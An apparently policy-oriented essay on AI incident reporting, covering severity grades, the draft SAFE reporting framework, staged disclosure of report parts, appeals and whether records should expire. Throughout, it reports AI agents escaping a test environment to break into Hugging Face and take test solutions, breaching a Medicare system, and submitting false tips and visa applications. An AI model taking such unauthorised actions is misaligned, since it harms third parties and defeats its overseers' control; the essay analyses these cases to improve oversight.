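INES grades harm and failed safeguards separately but keeps only the highest grade. An AI scale could keep both. The Medicare breach might get 0 or 1 for harm and 3 for safeguards, while the false tip might get 0 for harm and 1 for safeguards. Readers could see that neither did much damage and that the breach was a much worse failure of control.

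Grading the safeguards is probably the most useful remedy for the problem in the expected-harm example, because investigators can often find out which safeguards failed even when they can't estimate the chance of a disaster. The safeguards grade also needn't change just because the outcome was lucky.

Counting AI safeguards is harder than counting a reactor's, though. The nuclear method relies on independent layers, but an agent that finds one password may use it to get past three controls at once. Under the federal practices, developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", National Law Review reports. Unlike a pump fault, an agent can search for the next weakness, so two remaining layers may offer less protection against it than they would in a power plant. INES lets raters add a level when one fault disables several safeguards, and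 an AI scale would need this adjustment much more often.

### Lists of named events

An authority can also avoid grading severity by listing events that must always be reported. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for stolen or leaked model weights, a developer's loss of control over an AI system, and AI systems that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They think this approach is justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

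A list works best when its entries are easy to observe. An entry such as "loss of control" would restart the argument over the Medicare breach. "An agent took an unauthorised action on a system outside the test" would cover all three incidents in the table, and nobody would have to estimate the possible harm. It would also cover many trivial form submissions, so an authority might still need grades to decide which reports to read first.

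The main weakness of any list is that it contains only events somebody thought of. To get around this, Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced AI system. This is a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would be an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours.

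Suppose a developer's case includes the claim that its agent can't log in to outside systems without permission. If the agent then logs in to a clinic's system without permission, the claim is false and the developer has to report the incident, even if the method is new and nobody got hurt. This approach handles unfamiliar events better than a list does. But a developer that makes fewer or vaguer claims will have fewer incidents to report, so somebody independent would have to check the claims in advance. Many of the known incidents of 2026 also happened during testing, and Ortega's proposal covers only systems already available to the public, although he notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too.

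None of these remedies suits slow harms that affect hundreds of thousands of people, because there is no single event to grade, review or list. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the rate of such harms, as banks do with fraud losses, and escalating when it rises abnormally. If the share of ChatGPT users with signs of a mental health emergency rose from 0.07 to 0.10 percent, more than 200,000 additional people would show them each week at the same number of users. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently track different kinds of psychological harm. Escalating only when the rate rises would also miss the 500,000 people already affected.

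## Which parts of an AI incident report should be public, delayed or closed?

The most detailed proposal for releasing AI incident reports in stages starts with a list of named events. The list lets an authority decide, without grading any incidents, which ones companies must report.

### The SAFE draft

On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for comment. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Hugging Face, Nvidia and the security company CrowdStrike among the drafters, who came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group Nvidia had announced in July. Hugging Face was helping to write reporting rules within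 weeks of the attack by OpenAI's agents. The Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page lists the draft as open for comment, so it doesn't bind anyone yet.

Companies that join would have to report three kinds of event, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

- An AI system gets into or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
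- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to.

Under the draft, companies would also report certain near misses. A company would not be exempt from reporting if its agent mistook a real system for a simulation, because in the draft's words, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." But the list mostly concerns break-ins, so it might not cover the false murder tip in Philadelphia or the visa applications, both of which were submitted through web forms open to anyone.

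Members would have to preserve the agent's prompts and actions, and the permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) would be the "flight recorder".

The table applies SAFE's deadlines to the Medicare breach, assuming that every period starts when the developer detects the incident. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August.

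| Step | Deadline | Date in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the affected organisation | As soon as possible | From 12 August |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours | 15 August, if there was one |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 18 August |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, when appropriate | 11 September |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 10 November |

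Services Australia would have learned of the incident about four weeks earlier than it did, and the public 12 days earlier. But the 30-day deadline has broad exceptions. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft as making publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company's lawyers could find a legal constraint in almost any incident that might lead to a lawsuit.

OpenAI has since made a vaguer promise, telling Singapore in October 2026 that it would alert affected organisations immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred. It didn't commit to a deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said some governments want a deep analysis first while others want to know at once. SAFE's schedule would serve both groups, because the first notice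 doesn't have to wait for the report.

The draft has no formal safe harbour for companies that report. Who can block publication also matters. The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor or part of the industry will control SAFE's findings. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN development official, argues for a more specific rule in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, under which the organisation involved could correct errors and point out concrete risks but couldn't be the sole judge of whether publication is safe.

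SAFE's larger problem is that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI don't belong to it, as Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) notes. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic was the developer in all five cases whose dates were compared earlier, so SAFE wouldn't have bound the developer in any of them. An Nvidia executive replied that hundreds more companies were waiting for approval, but other companies can't report what happened inside OpenAI.

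### Different readers for different facts

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts information by who needs it. Details of how a developer trains and uses its models would go only to government. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. This more widely shared information includes incidents, near misses and cases where a company's own safety procedures failed.

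In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would tell the government how it trained the unreleased model that took part in the attack. Rival developers and outside experts would learn how the agents got out of the test and which safeguards failed. A developer would receive such reports only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to join.

Kolt and colleagues concede that the two groups overlap. A new method of training a model to obey limits is a safeguard, but a rival would also like to copy it. The framework also leaves out affected parties and the general public, so a hospital that buys an AI agent and has no reports to trade would learn nothing from it.

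Outsiders find some problems before the developer does, and they need a way to report them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues recommend that outside researchers file standard flaw reports, and that developers set up programs to handle these reports and promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. This safe harbour is different from the one missing from SAFE, which would protect the company that had the incident.

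Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describe a later project for reporting flaws that affect many companies' models at once. Their system, FLARE-AI, would send one report to every affected developer, security body and incident database. People filing a report must answer only six questions but can answer up to 30. The system is a demonstration for now and delivers reports to only a few organisations.

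The project also compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that their rules on anonymity and disclosure vary widely. This makes it riskier to send a report to many recipients, because the recipient with the loosest rules could disclose what the others would keep confidential. A shared report would need its release conditions attached, and each recipient would have to accept them.

### The Hugging Face report, part by part

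None of these proposals sets a separate release rule for each part of a report. The following table gives an example of such rules for the Hugging Face breach, though somebody with different priorities could reasonably change several rows. The dates count from 20 July 2026, when OpenAI detected its agents' part in the attack. The table does not cover how long each part should stay public.

| Part of the report | Treatment | What releases it | Latest date here |
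|---|---|---|---|
| That an attack occurred | Public almost at once | The attack ends, or four business days pass | 24 July |
| The developer and any model already on sale | Public almost at once | Somebody confirms whose agents they were | 24 July |
| The name of an unreleased model | Delayed release | The model goes on sale | Date of sale |
| The affected party | Its own choice | It agrees, or its users need a warning | None |
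| The cause | Delayed release | Day 30 for a first account, the end of the investigation for the rest | 19 August for the first account |
| Details of the victim's security flaw | Delayed release | 30 days after the victim fixes it | Depends on the repair |
| A method that works on other targets | Never public | Nothing, though tests for it can come out | None |
| Full logs | Never public | Nothing, though checked extracts can come out | With the final report |
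| Names of staff | Never public | Nothing | None |
| The fix | Delayed release | The developer completes it, or day 90 | 18 October |

The fact that an attack happened is the easiest part of a report to publish. Publishing it lets other companies check their own logs before deleting them, and a one-line notice gives attackers almost no useful information. A short delay makes sense only while the agents are still active. A company can publish the notice without knowing who was responsible, as Hugging Face did when it announced the attack before OpenAI had detected its own role.

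Naming the developer helps its customers and gives it a reason to be careful. But naming the wrong developer could do lasting damage, so someone has to confirm whose system was involved first. Confirming this can take time even inside the company. In a comment on the CircleID article, Justin Philip Flores describes engineers at Alibaba who mistook their own agent's escape for an ordinary security incident until they compared the firewall's records with the agent's.

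*Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, took part in the Hugging Face attack. Publishing the unreleased model's name in July would have told rivals something about OpenAI's plans and helped nobody else, since nobody could buy it. Once it goes on sale, buyers will have a good reason to know that it helped break into another company.

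The affected party did nothing to cause the attack, and naming it may attract other attackers. OpenAI lets organisations that its agents reached decide whether to be named, and publishes only a general account if they refuse. This is a good default, but it shouldn't let a company hide a danger to its own users. If the agents had read private files, those users would need to know which company had held the files. A public body such as Services Australia also has a weaker claim to anonymity than a private company, because voters are entitled to judge how it protects their data.

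The affected party should also be free to publish its own account. Hugging Face contained the attack with an open model, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says closed models had blocked the forensic work. He isn't neutral, because Nvidia promotes open models, but if he is right, this was a useful lesson that OpenAI had little reason to publish.

The main reason to delay publishing accounts of an incident's cause is that early ones are often wrong. The reason to publish them at all is that other developers can then check whether their own tests have the same weakness. A first account on day 30 could list the safeguards that failed and mark the rest as unknown. It would often have to describe the model's behaviour instead of a software fault. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic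 Threat Intel Sharing* that when a model uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish".

Exploitable details need two rules, depending on whether the flaw can be fully fixed. If the agents used a flaw in Hugging Face's servers, the details can come out 30 days after Hugging Face fixes it. Google publishes the details of flaws in software products after 90 days even without a fix, partly to put pressure on the maker, but doing that here would unfairly put pressure on the victim. A trick that gets agents out of many companies' test environments may never have a complete fix, so the authority could send it privately to other developers and publish only a test that shows whether a system is vulnerable. The Linux Foundation suggests that SAFE could publish reusable tests and rules for detecting attacks.

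Outside researchers will want the full logs, because they can't check the developer's account without them. But logs can contain passwords and personal data, and these may also include the solutions to a test, which the agents took from Hugging Face's database. Publishing the solutions would ruin the test for future models. An independent investigator could read the full logs, select the extracts that support the findings, and let Hugging Face check what outsiders could work out from them before they are published.

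Staff names can stay closed permanently. Readers need to know, for example, that an engineer left a filter half configured, but not which engineer. Job titles may identify people in a small team, so the report may have to refer to "a member of staff". The investigator still needs the names. Executives who made the important decisions can reasonably expect less protection than the people who carried them out.

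The fix is worth publishing because others can copy it and customers can ask whether it worked. Describing an unfinished fix might show attackers which weaknesses remain, so the details can wait until it is complete. But on day 90, the developer should have to say publicly whether the fix is complete. Otherwise a company could keep the details secret indefinitely by never finishing it.

### Would companies grade incidents down?

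If publication depends on the severity tier, a company has a reason to choose a low one. Suppose full publicity would cost it $2 million in lost business. Under a rule that keeps tiers 1 and 2 secret and publishes everything about tier 3, moving an incident from tier 3 to tier 2 saves the company $2 million.

A rule can reduce the temptation to report an incident at a lower tier by releasing more detail at each higher tier. If a bare notice for tier 1 costs the company $500,000, a notice with the cause for tier 2 costs $1.2 million, and a full account for tier 3 costs $2 million, moving down one tier saves at most $800,000. But reporting even a minor incident now costs the company $500,000, so it has more reason to hide minor incidents completely. Bare notices therefore suit events that an outsider has probably noticed. For events that appear only in the developer's own logs, publishing totals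 would discourage reporting less than publishing a notice for each event.

Companies can also avoid the rule by choosing different words. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that many companies collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, without calling them incidents or describing any harm. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, considers these records valuable. But if a law covers only what a company calls an "incident", the company can leave most of these records out of its reports. SAFE's list avoids this problem by naming what the agent did.

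Someone outside the company should be able to challenge its grade. Affected parties are the obvious choice, but their opinion can't be final either, since Services Australia also rated its own breach as low impact. The public reports in CSET's hybrid system would give the authority other accounts to compare. Neither of these would help with a near miss that only one engineer saw, so the authority would also need the power to inspect a random sample of the developer's low-graded records.

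### Lawsuits and candour

Under US law, a person suing over an injury must show harm, and an honest incident report may document the harm and its cause in the company's own words. McGregor argues that this is why companies, which know most about AI failures, are reluctant to record them. He cites a March 2026 verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while plaintiffs in about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the result.

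SAFE could increase this risk because members would have to preserve so much evidence. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and concludes that lawyers could demand the preserved logs. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that companies had given "very little pushback". This is weak evidence because he spoke for one of the companies behind the draft, and the developers with the most to lose hadn't joined.

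But this objection applies more to keeping records than to publishing them, because a court can order a company to hand over its logs whether or not it has published a summary. Publication does make some lawsuits more likely, since people may learn from it that an AI system harmed them. Those lawsuits are costly for the company, but the people harmed may deserve compensation.

A law could keep a report out of court without protecting the facts behind it. Patients could still sue over a missed scan and use the clinic's records to prove it, but they couldn't use the engineer's admission in the report. The FAA's program for pilots works similarly. Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get, especially after the failures of 2026. He adds that air traffic controllers can see a plane on radar without any report, while an AI oversight body may have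 only what the developer volunteers. Accascina largely accepts this point, replying that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record.

McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That may make the company's products safer, but other developers would learn nothing from the incidents. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where they have experience and face less opposition, before collecting reports on other harms. At first, such a register would include the Hugging Face breach but not a case where a chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager.

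### Does secrecy protect safety or reputations?

A company can nearly always say that publication would be dangerous. In response, Accascina proposes keeping individual reports confidential and publishing their lessons, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. He argues that if the lessons stay inside a members' network, developers outside it will repeat mistakes that the members already understand, and the members may suffer the results.

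An authority could apply this by asking a company that wants to withhold a passage what harm publishing it would cause, who would be harmed, and what event would end the danger. "Attackers could use the same password until Hugging Face changes it on Friday" answers all three questions. "Customers could lose confidence in us" describes a harm to the company that would last as long as the incident looked bad.

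Buyers, though, need to know whose product failed as well as what was learned, so the table treats the developer's name separately from the confidential report.

### When there are only a few developers

As with California's annual summaries, removing the developer's name often won't hide its identity. If an anonymous summary of the Hugging Face case read "In July, an unreleased model broke into a company that hosts AI models," anyone who followed the news would recognise OpenAI.

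Poor anonymity also hurts companies that had no incident. If readers can narrow a report down to five developers, the four innocent ones fall under suspicion too. Chilean borrowers with clean records had a similar problem when lenders could no longer see who had defaulted. Naming the developer may be fairer to the other four than a weak attempt to hide its identity.

Near-miss reports can still be anonymous if the authority combines enough of them. For example, it could publish the count for a category only when at least five companies had contributed to it, and otherwise merge the category with a related one or wait another year. Far more companies use AI agents than build the most advanced models, so reports from banks or shops would be easier to disguise than reports from the few developers.

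### Who decides, and who can appeal?

Some disputes will remain under any rule. OpenAI might argue on day 25 that publishing the cause in full would help attackers, while Hugging Face wants it published. Neither company should make the final decision, because both have reputations to protect. A government agency shouldn't make it either if its own system was breached.

SAFE's draft would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers", which leaves disputes to a body run by its own members. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start another industry body by early 2027 to set standards for advanced models. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would be independent of government. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a US-backed standards body in July and compared it to FINRA. Such a body would have the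 technical knowledge to judge whether a detail is dangerous. But the three companies would be creating the body that judged their own incidents, so it would be better suited to advising on disclosure than deciding it.

Where a law requires the report, the authority that receives it is the natural first judge. An appeal could work as follows:

1. Everything comes out on its normal date unless the developer or an affected party objects to a particular passage at least five working days earlier. The objection has to name the harm and the event that would end it.
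2. The authority takes comments from the other side and decides within ten working days. It publishes the passages that nobody disputes on time.
3. Either side can appeal to a panel that took no part in the first decision. The panel includes a security expert and somebody who represents the public, and it has 21 days.
4. The disputed passage stays closed during the appeal, because nobody can take back a secret after publication.
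5. If the panel agrees to withhold the passage, it sets a date on which the passage comes out unless the objector proves that the danger continues.
6. A court can review whether the panel followed the law.

Urgent dangers need a faster process. If other companies are exposed to the same attack, the authority should warn them privately on the first day, regardless of whether or when the public version is released.

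People can't challenge the removal of a passage if they don't know it existed, so the published report should mark each gap and give the reason in general terms, such as "unfixed security flaw, next review on 1 March". Somebody also needs access to the closed passages and the right to appeal for their release, because otherwise only companies that wanted more secrecy would appeal. This can't be the panel member who represents the public, because someone on the panel can't also argue one side.

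## Should a public record of an AI incident ever expire?

There appears to be no published proposal to make AI incident records expire. The nearest idea comes from *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice* (2026), which proposes letting the state keep people's criminal records but barring officials from using them in certain decisions after a set time. Most of the arguments for and against a similar rule for AI developers have to come from other fields.

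### Reasons to let a record go

Developers often replace an AI model within months. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same in 2026, because a product can change substantially while keeping its brand name. A hospital choosing an assistant in 2030 might reject one because of a failure in 2026, even though the 2026 and 2030 versions share little except the name. It might then buy from a competitor whose record is clean only because the company is new.

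A developer might also report an incident more readily if it knew the record would come down. The size of this effect depends on when the publicity hurts the developer. Suppose a published record costs a developer $300,000 in lost sales in the first year, and the loss halves every year after that. The total approaches $600,000 if the record stays up forever and is $581,250 if it expires after five years. Expiry saves the developer about 3 percent, which probably wouldn't affect whether it reports.

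Expiry saves a developer much more if buyers check the register before every contract. If a public record cost the developer a steady $100,000 a year for 20 years, a five-year limit would cut the total from $2 million to $500,000. Nobody has tested whether AI developers would respond to such a limit. The Danish air traffic controllers who began reporting their mistakes were promised confidentiality, which is a much stronger reassurance than an expiry date.

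### Do companies deserve a fresh start?

An old incident record seems to do a company much less harm than an old criminal record does a person. Someone convicted at 19 may have to live with the record for another 60 years, and it can make it hard to find a job or rent a flat. A company can change its name, sell the product or close, and its owners can start another one. Its investors accepted a risk when they bought their shares.

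The claim sometimes has merit. A start-up with three employees is almost as easy to ruin as a person, and people who join a company in 2031 had nothing to do with what it did in 2026. But a note on the record that the developer fixed the fault and replaced its managers would help both without hiding the incident. *The Imperishable Record* accepts that the state may have good reasons to keep old records even when they are about people, including accountability, research and the interests of victims.

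### What researchers would lose

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news coverage of AI incidents into 14 themes. Some themes make up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. If old records expired, a recurring problem could look new each time it returned.

Some research also needs company names and exact dates. *Whose Risks Count?* tests whether companies had warned their investors about the type of risk behind each incident. It checks the annual filing in force on the day of the incident, then the company's next periodic filing. If a register removed the company's name or the date, researchers could not make this comparison.

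Researchers also have to reclassify old records as the technology changes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* gives the example of categories based on the AI methods in use before transformers, the design behind today's language models. Most current incidents would fall under "other". Anyone who writes better categories has to apply them to the earlier incidents too. The OECD has been doing this with incidents it collected before November 2024, which is possible only because it kept the records.

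Patterns that develop over years would also be harder to see, as with the doctor whose three settlements disappeared from California's website together. If a developer has the same kind of failure every three years and each record expires after five, the register will never show more than two at once.

### The name, the rating or the record

A register could remove the developer's name from a record, stop counting the record towards a public safety rating, or take down the whole record.

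The rating is the best candidate for a time limit. Old incidents could stop counting toward it, as old violations do in US trucking safety scores, while the records stay online.

For a rating based on incident counts, reporting bias would be a worse problem than old data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. Of the 336 records where a generative AI agent took the action, 24 percent involved real harm, but this rises to 31 percent when records from a single research website are left out. Companies that disclose more also become more visible, so Kumar and colleagues say the catalogue can't support rankings of vendors. Expiry wouldn't fix this, because the newest records have the same bias.

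Removing the developer's name from a record after some years would keep the technical lesson, but readers could often guess which of the few large developers was involved. Removing names would also stop readers from connecting one company's incidents. The register could replace each name with a permanent code, such as "Developer 14", so researchers could still follow the company over time. But anyone who identified Developer 14 in one record would then know which other incidents in the register were its own.

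Taking down the whole record is the hardest option to justify, because it removes information about the cause and the fix along with the embarrassing details. Limiting how the record is used would be less drastic. For example, a government could tell its purchasing officers to ignore incidents that are more than eight years old and involve a model no longer on sale, while leaving the records public. It could enforce this rule only in its own contracts.

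### Four possible triggers

Suppose an agent breaks into a company's server in March 2027 and the authority publishes a record in September. An independent tester confirms the fix in December 2027. The developer retires the model in June 2028. The developer's next model causes an incident in February 2029, and nothing further happens.

| Trigger | When the 2027 record comes down | Who can influence the date |
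|---|---|---|
| Five years after publication | September 2032 | Whoever sets the term |
| Verified fix | December 2027 | The developer and the tester |
| Retirement of the model | June 2028 | The developer |
| Three years without an incident | February 2032 | The developer, by preventing incidents or by failing to find them |

The first record could therefore stay up for three months or for five years. If it expired once the problem was fixed or the model was retired, it would be gone by the time of the second incident, and readers wouldn't know that the developer had had an earlier one.

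A fixed term is the easiest expiry rule to administer and the hardest to manipulate. The term should start when the record is published rather than when the incident happens, because developers can take a long time to notice an incident. If a two-year term started at the incident, a break-in that took 14 months to find would be public for at most ten months.

Removing a record once a fix is verified would give the developer a reason to repair the fault, but it would also hide the fix from other developers who need it. A better response is to change the record's status from "open" to "fixed". Somebody with access to the developer's systems would have to verify the fix, because public sources usually aren't detailed enough. For 390 of their 487 records, Kumar and colleagues found nothing in the sources about how the safeguards had performed.

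Expiring a record when the model is retired makes sense if the model was the problem. Often the model is only part of the problem, because an agent's failures also depend on the passwords and tools it has. The half-configured filter in the clinic case could have let the next model out just as easily. A developer could also retire a model early to clear its record, then sell a slightly altered version under another name. If anyone can download a model, copies may stay in use long after its developer stops supporting it.

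Retiring a model can also make the facts of an incident harder to check. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents for ten years after a system goes on the market. But *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the exact model available to run. An outsider who doubts the official account may therefore be unable to reproduce the failure.

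### How many clean years are enough?

A period without incidents seems the fairest trigger for expiry, because a developer has to earn it. A simple statistical model could set the length of the period. Suppose developers average 0.5 incidents a year, and incidents at each developer happen independently at a constant rate. Nobody knows a new developer's rate, so the model starts with a gamma distribution over the possible rates, with a shape of 1 and a rate parameter of 2. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate parameter, or 0.5.

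Each incident adds 1 to the shape, and each year of observation adds 1 to the rate. If a developer has *k* incidents in its first year and then *t* years with none, its expected rate is

(1 + *k*) / (3 + *t*) incidents a year.

| Incidents in the first year | Expected rate after that year | After 1 clean year | After 3 clean years | After 7 clean years | Clean years needed to return to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
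| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 7 |

Each additional incident adds two incident-free years to the wait before a record expires. A five-year term for everyone would therefore be too long for a developer with one incident and too short for a developer with four.

The waiting times depend heavily on the assumed average. The estimate returns to 0.5 exactly when the developer's own history averages 0.5 incidents a year, such as after four incidents in eight years. If the industry average were 0.25, the developer with one incident would need three clean years and the developer with four would need 15. Nobody knows the true average for AI developers, and if the average developer is unsafe, an estimate that has returned to the average doesn't mean a developer is safe.

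The wait also depends on whether the authority counts repeats of the same failure as one incident or many, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as an unresolved question. Anthropic would need one clean year if the authority counted the 20 mistaken visa applications as one incident, and 39 clean years if it counted them as 20 incidents in the same year.

Undetected incidents are a more serious problem. Suppose two developers each have one incident a year on average, twice the assumed rate. The first searches its logs carefully and finds 90 percent of its incidents, while the second searches carelessly and finds 10 percent. The chance of going seven years with no known incident, and so clearing its record, is about 0.2 percent for the first developer and 50 percent for the second. A rule like this would give developers an incentive to stop looking for incidents.

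Automated monitoring won't necessarily solve this. *Open Problems* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. An authority could require a minimum standard of searching for incidents before it counts a year as clean, but it would need its own inspectors to check that the standard was met. It would also have to restore an expired record if an old incident came to light.

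The assumption of a constant rate is less reliable when a developer changes models. After four incidents in its first year, a developer has an expected rate of 1.67 incidents per year. Suppose it then replaces its model, and the authority decides that evidence about the old one is only half as relevant. The formula now treats the history as two incidents in half a year, and the expected rate falls to (1 + 2) / (2 + 0.5) = 1.2. The developer looks safer before the new model has even been used, only because the authority has less relevant evidence about it. The choice of one half is also a guess.

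The model also doesn't account for how much work the agents do. A developer whose agents do ten times as many tasks as before, with the same number of incidents, has improved a great deal, but its expected rate wouldn't reflect that. An authority that published the assumptions could use the calculation to help decide how much weight an old incident should have in a rating, but the calculation isn't strong enough to justify deleting any records.

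### What existing archives do

The main public collections of AI incidents don't depend on developers to report, so promising that records will expire would do little to bring in more of them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two of these collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which also covers controversies. Anyone can submit a case to either, editors review it before publication, and neither offers an incentive for reporting.

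Atherton and McGregor's guide for editors of the AI Incident Database sets no age at which a record comes down, but it lets editors amend records. They can add later reports, change the description if the essential facts change, and note an investigation or a fix. They should correct errors openly. If a company settles a lawsuit without admitting fault, the record should still describe the wrongdoing as alleged. Editors can reclassify or remove an incident if later evidence no longer supports the claim that AI was involved. When they merge duplicate entries, the old entry's number leads to the surviving entry.

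The AI Incident Database gives individuals more protection than it gives companies. Editors should normally leave out the name of a harmed person who matters only incidentally, such as an elderly victim of a scam. Under the database's *Privacy Policy*, people can submit incidents anonymously, and people in some places, including California and the EU, may have a right to have their personal information deleted. The policy gives no similar right to a developer that dislikes an accurate record.

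The OECD's monitor is harder to correct because it is largely automatic. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models identify news stories that describe incidents or hazards and write the summaries. The OECD doesn't independently verify the stories and warns that the monitor may contain errors. Its methodology describes no procedure for correcting or removing an entry.

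The OECD's incident monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event by mistake. If a newspaper reports that an AI system caused a crash and retracts the report two weeks later, the retraction probably won't be added to the original entry. A working correction procedure would help a wrongly blamed developer more than having the record expire after ten years.

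The *Agent Incident Registry* never reuses a record's number and keeps a history of corrections. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for AI agents and could benefit from making agents look dangerous. They planned a correction process independent of the company, but it wasn't running when they completed the catalogue in September 2026.

The AI Incident Database accepts anonymous submissions, while AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form asks for a real name and promises strict confidentiality. A named source is easier to question, but an employee who fears losing her job has to trust AIAAIC to keep that promise.

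### Copies that nobody can recall

An authority that takes down its own page can't recall the copies. The AI Incident Database instructs its editors to save the full text of the news reports behind each incident, so a report can survive there after the newspaper deletes it. MIT's incident tracker uses the same reports. The database's yearly totals appear in the AI Index, an annual report on the field, and from there in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which has its own dated archive.

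*Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database transferred enough data in November 2025 for nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole collection. Most visitors probably looked at only a few pages, but even a handful of complete downloads would put the records beyond anyone's control.

Some people who run copies would refuse to delete them. *Takedown & legal process* is the policy of a private website that mirrors US federal records. When a court has dismissed or expunged a person's case, the site adds a reply and a reference to the outcome but leaves the original in place. It argues that the constitutional right to free speech protects republication of public records. If the site won't remove a page about an expunged case, it is unlikely to remove one about a company just because the official record is old.

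If an incident's record expired, purchasing officers and busy customers who check only the official register would no longer see the incident. But a buyer who searched further might find a newspaper report from the first week, without the official finding about the cause or the confirmation that the developer had fixed it. A developer that had handled the incident well could therefore be worse off than if the record had stayed public.

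### Opening closed details with time

Confidential details are easier to control than public ones, because usually only the developer and the authority have them. An authority could therefore end secrecy after a set time, which is the opposite of making a public record expire. A confidential report might become public after ten years unless somebody showed that a particular passage was still dangerous. This would cover the reports that California, New York and Illinois now keep confidential with no end date.

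The speed at which AI changes is at least as good a reason for this rule as it is for expiry. If a 2026 model's failures are too old to be useful to a buyer in 2036, the methods used to train it are probably too old to help a rival.

Some passages should stay confidential even then, including attack methods that still work, patients' records and the names of staff. The engineer in the clinic case might still write less freely if she expected her words to be published in 2036, even without her name. But most lawsuits over the incident would be finished by then, which would remove one of the main reasons for a company to discourage candour.

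The rule would also need someone to keep the file. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, so the evidence behind a report due to be published after ten might be gone by then. A law could make the developer keep everything until publication, but the developer might close before then. The authority should take its own copy of the important evidence when it receives the final report.
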